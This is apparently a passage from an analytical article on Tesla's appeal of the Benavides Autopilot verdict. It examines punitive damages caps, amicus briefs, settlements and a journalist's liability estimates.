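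If Tesla describes that ruling correctly, Lambert's July article is misleading about the award. He wrote that the verdict mattered because a jury could compare Tesla's marketing with what Autopilot did and "assign punitive damages for it". The jurors may well have been angry about the marketing, but Bloom had told the parties that Musk's words were not a basis for punishing Tesla.

### Did two judges and a jury reach "the same conclusion"?

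The clearest ruling against Tesla's marketing came from California, where an administrative judge ruled in December 2025 that the company's use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, Lambert reported in February 2026. The judge also called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false". Tesla uses that name for its more capable driver-assistance product, which still requires supervision.

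According to Lambert, Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its sales in California only by agreeing to drop the Autopilot name, in the same week that Bloom's decision to uphold the Benavides verdict became public. Tesla also stopped offering Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada.

In that article, Lambert wrote that Tesla had encouraged drivers to rely too much on Autopilot, failed to add safeguards such as geofencing, and then blamed the drivers. He said a jury, a federal judge and the California judge had "all reached the same conclusion", although they had decided different things.

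The jury came closest to answering this question. It found Tesla partly responsible after hearing about both the marketing and the missing safeguards, but its verdict doesn't show how much the marketing mattered. The jurors also didn't have to decide whether Tesla had misrepresented Autopilot, because Judge Bloom had dismissed that claim before the trial.

Bloom ruled first that a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs, and later that the evidence supported the verdict. Neither ruling required her to agree with the jury. She called "Autopilot" a "potentially confusing term" when explaining why jurors should consider the failure-to-warn claim, but she did not find that Tesla had misled anyone.

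The California judge found Tesla's marketing misleading. As Lambert describes it, however, the ruling was about product names, and the judge did not decide whether Tesla should have used geofencing or whether its marketing had caused a crash.

Lambert could have made a better case by citing NHTSA. Much like Lambert, the regulator concluded that the name "Autopilot" invited drivers to trust the system too much and that the system did too little to keep them attentive. But its findings were about Tesla drivers in general, so they can't show why McGee trusted his car.

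## What has happened since to the verdict and to Tesla's other crash lawsuits?

Tesla's appeal against the Benavides verdict was apparently still undecided in early December 2026. Since the verdict, the company has settled several other Autopilot lawsuits, and Lambert has argued that many more are coming and could cost it billions of dollars.

### Tesla's record before the verdict

Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. One was the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot, as Nayak (2023) reported in *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn’t at fault in first lawsuit*. Most cases never reached trial. According to Fortune, courts had dismissed many similar lawsuits and Tesla had settled others.

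Tesla's most useful precedent is *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida case over the death of a Tesla driver in 2019. A trial judge ruled in 2023 that the plaintiff could ask a jury for punitive damages, but a state appeals court overturned that ruling in February 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's current appeal, quotes the court's reasoning that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it. The court therefore concluded that the plaintiff could not show that Tesla knew, or should have known, that the system was likely to kill or badly injure someone.

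### Did the verdict open the floodgates?

Six days after the Benavides verdict, Lambert wrote in Electrek's *The Tesla Autopilot lawsuit floodgates are open* (2025) that Tesla's main defence had failed. He said the company had for years pointed to its warnings and held drivers responsible for every crash, but had now settled a suit over a fatal 2018 crash and lost a trial over one in 2019. He expected many more lawsuits because many more Teslas had used driver assistance since those crashes.

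His main example was *Maldonado v. Tesla*, another case led by Brett Schreiber, the Benavides plaintiffs' lawyer. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a pickup truck on a California highway and killed Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old whose father was driving him home from a soccer game. Schreiber thought this case was stronger than Benavides because the crash happened on the kind of road Autopilot was built for. He also said that three senior Autopilot leaders, Sterling Anderson, CJ Moore and Andrej Karpathy, had testified that Musk's public claims were untrue of the cars Tesla was selling.

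Lambert expected that testimony to help dozens of other plaintiffs once it became evidence at trial, but the case seems to have ended before a jury could hear it. In February 2026 he reported in Electrek that Tesla had settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits. One was over the death of a 15-year-old in California and is almost certainly Maldonado. He did not identify the other three or say what Tesla paid. In an April article he gave the number as both "at least four" and a "half-dozen".

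Lambert says Tesla settled to avoid more discovery and more verdicts. That is plausible for Maldonado, which was due to go to trial by the end of 2025. But Tesla was already settling such cases before it lost in Miami, and Lambert offers no evidence that Tesla has settled more often or paid more since then, so he hasn't shown that the verdict changed its behaviour.

It is also unclear whether the verdict led to more lawsuits. In January 2026 relatives or representatives of a family of four sued over a Model X that allegedly veered into oncoming traffic and killed them all. In March a Cybertruck owner sued after her truck, running on Full Self-Driving, allegedly tried to drive off a Houston overpass. Her suit accuses Tesla of negligence for keeping Musk as chief executive. But people were suing Tesla over crashes long before the verdict, and Lambert gives no filing figures from before and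 after it. His February, April and July articles don't report a second Autopilot verdict against the company.

Some future plaintiffs will have weaker facts than those in Benavides. In Texas, a Model 3 driver crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old grandmother. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot. In Benavides, McGee had pressed the pedal only lightly, and both sides agreed that Autopilot was still steering. Tesla's accelerator defence would be much stronger in a case like the Texas crash, especially with a federal agency's finding to support it.

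### How Lambert reached $14.5 billion

Lambert's estimates of Tesla's liability have varied widely. In August 2025 he wrote of "tens of billions of dollars", apparently counting liability both for crashes and for Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. In February 2026 he predicted billions in settlements and verdicts over the next few years. He then published a table of 21 items totaling $2.7 billion to $14.5 billion in Electrek's *Tesla is facing up to $14.5 billion in lawsuits*.

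The columns add up, but crash lawsuits account for only $1 billion to $5 billion. A shareholder suit over Tesla's robotaxi programme accounts for another $1 billion to $5 billion. The rest includes racial discrimination claims at the Fremont factory, complaints about odometers and battery range, and several regulatory investigations, which aren't lawsuits. Lambert repeated the $14.5 billion figure in his July article about the Benavides appeal without explaining this, so readers could easily have taken it as the cost of crashes.

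He based the crash estimate on 50 to 60 fatal crashes involving Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. He assumed each could bring a verdict of $100 million to $300 million or a settlement of $20 million to $60 million. Fifty settlements of $20 million each would cost $1 billion, and 50 verdicts of $100 million each would cost $5 billion.

This is too simple. It assumes that Tesla pays for every death, although Tesla has won at trial and some families may never sue. Many of the crashes date from 2016 to 2020, so the deadline for suing has probably passed in some cases. The verdict range is based on a single award, mostly punitive damages, to bystanders who had done nothing wrong. A Tesla driver who was looking at a phone would be a much less sympathetic plaintiff. Lambert gives no source for his settlement range. Its upper end matches the Benavides plaintiffs' $60 million offer to settle, which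 Tesla turned down.

The estimate may also be too low in one respect, because it leaves out crashes that injured people without killing them. Lambert says there are hundreds of lawsuits over such crashes, though his table lists the category as "dozens+". He concedes that the realistic total for all 21 items may be closer to $3–5 billion, and that even $14.5 billion would not threaten Tesla, which has about $40 billion in cash.

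Some of the other items could shrink too. Lambert values a class action by California buyers of Full Self-Driving at $100 million to $500 million, but Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to break up the classes, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Tesla argues that there is no evidence that every buyer saw the webpage statement at issue, much as it argued in Miami that McGee had not heard Musk's claims.

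### From the $60 million offer to the appeal

In an August 2025 court filing, the plaintiffs' lawyers in Benavides disclosed that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, Fortune reported. That is about a quarter of what Tesla now owes.

Later that month Tesla filed its 71-page post-trial motion, asking Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. Besides its complaints about the crash data and Musk's statements, Tesla objected that jurors had heard about Autopilot accidents unlike McGee's. It also called the compensatory damages excessive. The jury had valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, though his lawyers had asked for $54 million, and Tesla argued that he should get at most $15 million. Together with a smaller cut to one parent's award, that reduction would have lowered Tesla's share of the compensatory damages from about $43 million to $23 million.

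Bloom denied the post-trial motion in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, as No. 26-10858. Lambert confused the motion with the appeal in July when he wrote in Electrek that Tesla had "filed and lost an appeal with literally no new argument". Tesla had lost the motion, and Lambert reported in the same article that the appeal was pending. The lack of new arguments matters less on appeal, since appeals courts generally expect the parties to rely on arguments they have already made to the trial judge.

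### How much Tesla might end up paying

Much of what Tesla could owe depends on how the appeals court treats the $200 million in punitive damages. The table shows what Tesla would owe, before interest and costs, if the court upheld its liability and left the compensatory damages unchanged.

| Limit on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Three times all compensatory damages ($387,000,000) | $200,000,000 | $242,570,000 |
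| Three times Tesla's share | $127,710,000 | $170,280,000 |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42,570,000 | $85,140,000 |
| No punitive damages allowed | $0 | $42,570,000 |

Lambert wrote in February that refusing the $60 million offer "cost the company dearly". That is true of the current judgment, and would still be true if the court reduced the punitive damages to either amount in the table. But if the court threw out the punitive damages, Tesla would owe less than the plaintiffs had offered to accept.

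Florida law generally limits punitive damages to three times "the amount of compensatory damages awarded to each claimant". The limit can be higher if a company acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and knew how dangerous its conduct was, but the plaintiffs gave up that argument. The two sides disagree about which amount to multiply. The plaintiffs use the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million and would not reduce the punitive award. Bloom also used the full $129 million, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

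Tesla multiplies only its own 33% share. It argues that the plaintiffs were never "awarded" the rest from Tesla, and that the other reading would produce absurd results. Under that reading, a company found 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages.

Tesla also relies on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds*, a 2023 tobacco case. The jury set the loss at $300,000 and found the company half responsible, and the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive damages with the company's $150,000 share. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm and policy centre, told the Eleventh Circuit that *Coates* "effectively forecloses" the plaintiffs' position. Tesla was more careful and admitted in its motion that the Florida court had not expressly decided how the cap works. Even so, *Coates* and the word "awarded" make this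 Tesla's best argument for a reduction.

Tesla argues for a one-to-one limit under the US Constitution, which bars "grossly excessive" punitive damages. Courts consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law allows for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that when compensatory damages are substantial, the limit on punitive damages may be an equal amount. Tesla says the $200 million in punitive damages is 4.7 times its share of the compensatory damages. It is about 1.6 times the full $129 million.

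Because of that "perhaps," the judges could allow a ratio above one to one, particularly in a case where someone died. Tesla's comparison with civil penalties is also weak. Tesla cites a maximum federal fine of $21,000 per vehicle and counts only McGee's car, because a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case. But the Chamber acknowledges that the same law allows fines of up to $105 million for a related series of violations. Tesla has a stronger objection to the plaintiffs' lawyers telling jurors that the company was worth about $77 billion and that $236 million was a rounding error to it. The Supreme Court has held that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award.

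Tesla relies on *Banner* in seeking to eliminate the punitive damages completely. Federal courts applying Florida law normally must follow the state's appeals courts unless there is good reason to think the Florida Supreme Court would disagree. Bloom treated *Banner* as a ruling on whether a plaintiff could add a punitive damages claim, made by a court that didn't have the evidence she had seen. The Foundation replies that the *Banner* plaintiff asked to add the claim only after discovery had finished. That weakens one of Bloom's distinctions, but it doesn't show that the evidence in the two cases was the same.

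### What Tesla's supporters argue, and Lambert's reply

On 9 July 2026 several groups that are not parties to the case filed amicus briefs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, joined by two trade associations and a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, warned that the verdict would be an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs had faulted Tesla for not adding safeguards to a car that already had Autopilot. By that logic, the Chamber said, Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance at all. It added that jurors tend to judge old products with hindsight, although Florida law requires them to use the standards of the time.

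This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the car should have braked for the Tahoe, since carmakers did not commonly offer braking for hazards outside the lane in 2019. But it is a poor answer to the argument about geofencing, because a car without Autopilot doesn't need a geofence when its driver has to steer everywhere.

The Chamber also says McGee "overrode every safety feature" in the car, but he had not overridden Autosteer. It argues that Tesla had no duty to warn of a danger as obvious as speeding past a stop sign while looking for a phone. Before the trial, Bloom had considered much the same argument and refused to dismiss the failure-to-warn claim.

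The Washington Legal Foundation addressed only punitive damages. It argued that courts should rule them out in a strict-liability case, where plaintiffs need not prove negligence, if the manufacturer met industry standards, if it took steps to reduce the risk, or if somebody else was mainly to blame. It said all three conditions applied to Tesla.

Not all the decisions the Foundation cites support such firm rules. It cites one federal decision for the view that meeting industry standards counts against punitive damages "even if not dispositive alone". To show that manufacturers aren't responsible for reckless drivers, it cites a case in which Apple escaped liability for a driver distracted by an iPhone, but an iPhone doesn't steer the car, as Autopilot does. Its point about Tesla's safety work is stronger, because the Florida Supreme Court has refused punitive damages against a carmaker that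 tested and modified a dangerous design. Tesla studied driver attention and introduced the three-strike lockout in 2016, which makes it harder to call its conduct equivalent to manslaughter.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, and his counterparts in Alabama and Georgia filed another brief. Electrek reported that they asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they wanted it to remove the punitive damages or at least reduce them to $127.7 million, three times the "net compensatory damages". They too argued that excessive awards discourage useful inventions.

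Lambert grants that the states' legal argument has "a real academic pedigree" but calls Tesla "a strange hill to pick" because a judge had sanctioned it for withholding crash data. His objection doesn't answer that argument, and it rests on a mix-up of two cases. His article says the Benavides judge found "willful" and "deliberate" violations, but Judge Robinson made those findings in the Garcia case. Bloom, the Benavides judge, sanctioned Tesla for negligence in April 2025 and later ruled that its handling of the data was not a reason for punitive damages.

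He also says capping punitive damages at three times compensation would "substantially defang" the verdict. But Florida already has that cap, and the dispute is over how to calculate it. Even by the states' figures, Tesla would still owe almost two-thirds of the punitive award. Lambert is probably right, though, that the outside briefs will matter less than Tesla's own.

### The donation and Senate Bill 1616

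Lambert also raises a question about Uthmeier's motives in his July article. About three weeks before Uthmeier filed the brief, his fundraising committee accepted $25,000 from a political committee tied to the Southern Group, a lobbying firm that represents Tesla in Florida. The firm had recently begun lobbying for Tesla on liability for driver-assistance systems. Two days before the filing, the Tampa Bay Times described three other cases in which Uthmeier's office intervened in lawsuits shortly after his committee took $25,000 from people or companies involved.

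The journalist Jason Garcia, who first reported the timing, said there was no proof that the donation was connected to Tesla, because the Southern Group has many clients. Lambert agrees, calling the timing "suggestive and nothing more", and notes that attorneys general often file briefs about punitive damages. But he then treats Tesla as the donor, saying that Uthmeier has a habit of helping donors in court and is "now doing it" for Tesla.

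Tesla might also get help from Florida's legislature. Republican senator Tom Leek filed Senate Bill 1616, which would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee on 13 March 2026, but Leek can file it again, and he is tentatively in line to become Senate president after the 2030 elections. Lambert expects the bill to return if the punitive award survives. A new law probably wouldn't undo the Benavides judgment, but it could make similar awards much harder to win in Florida.
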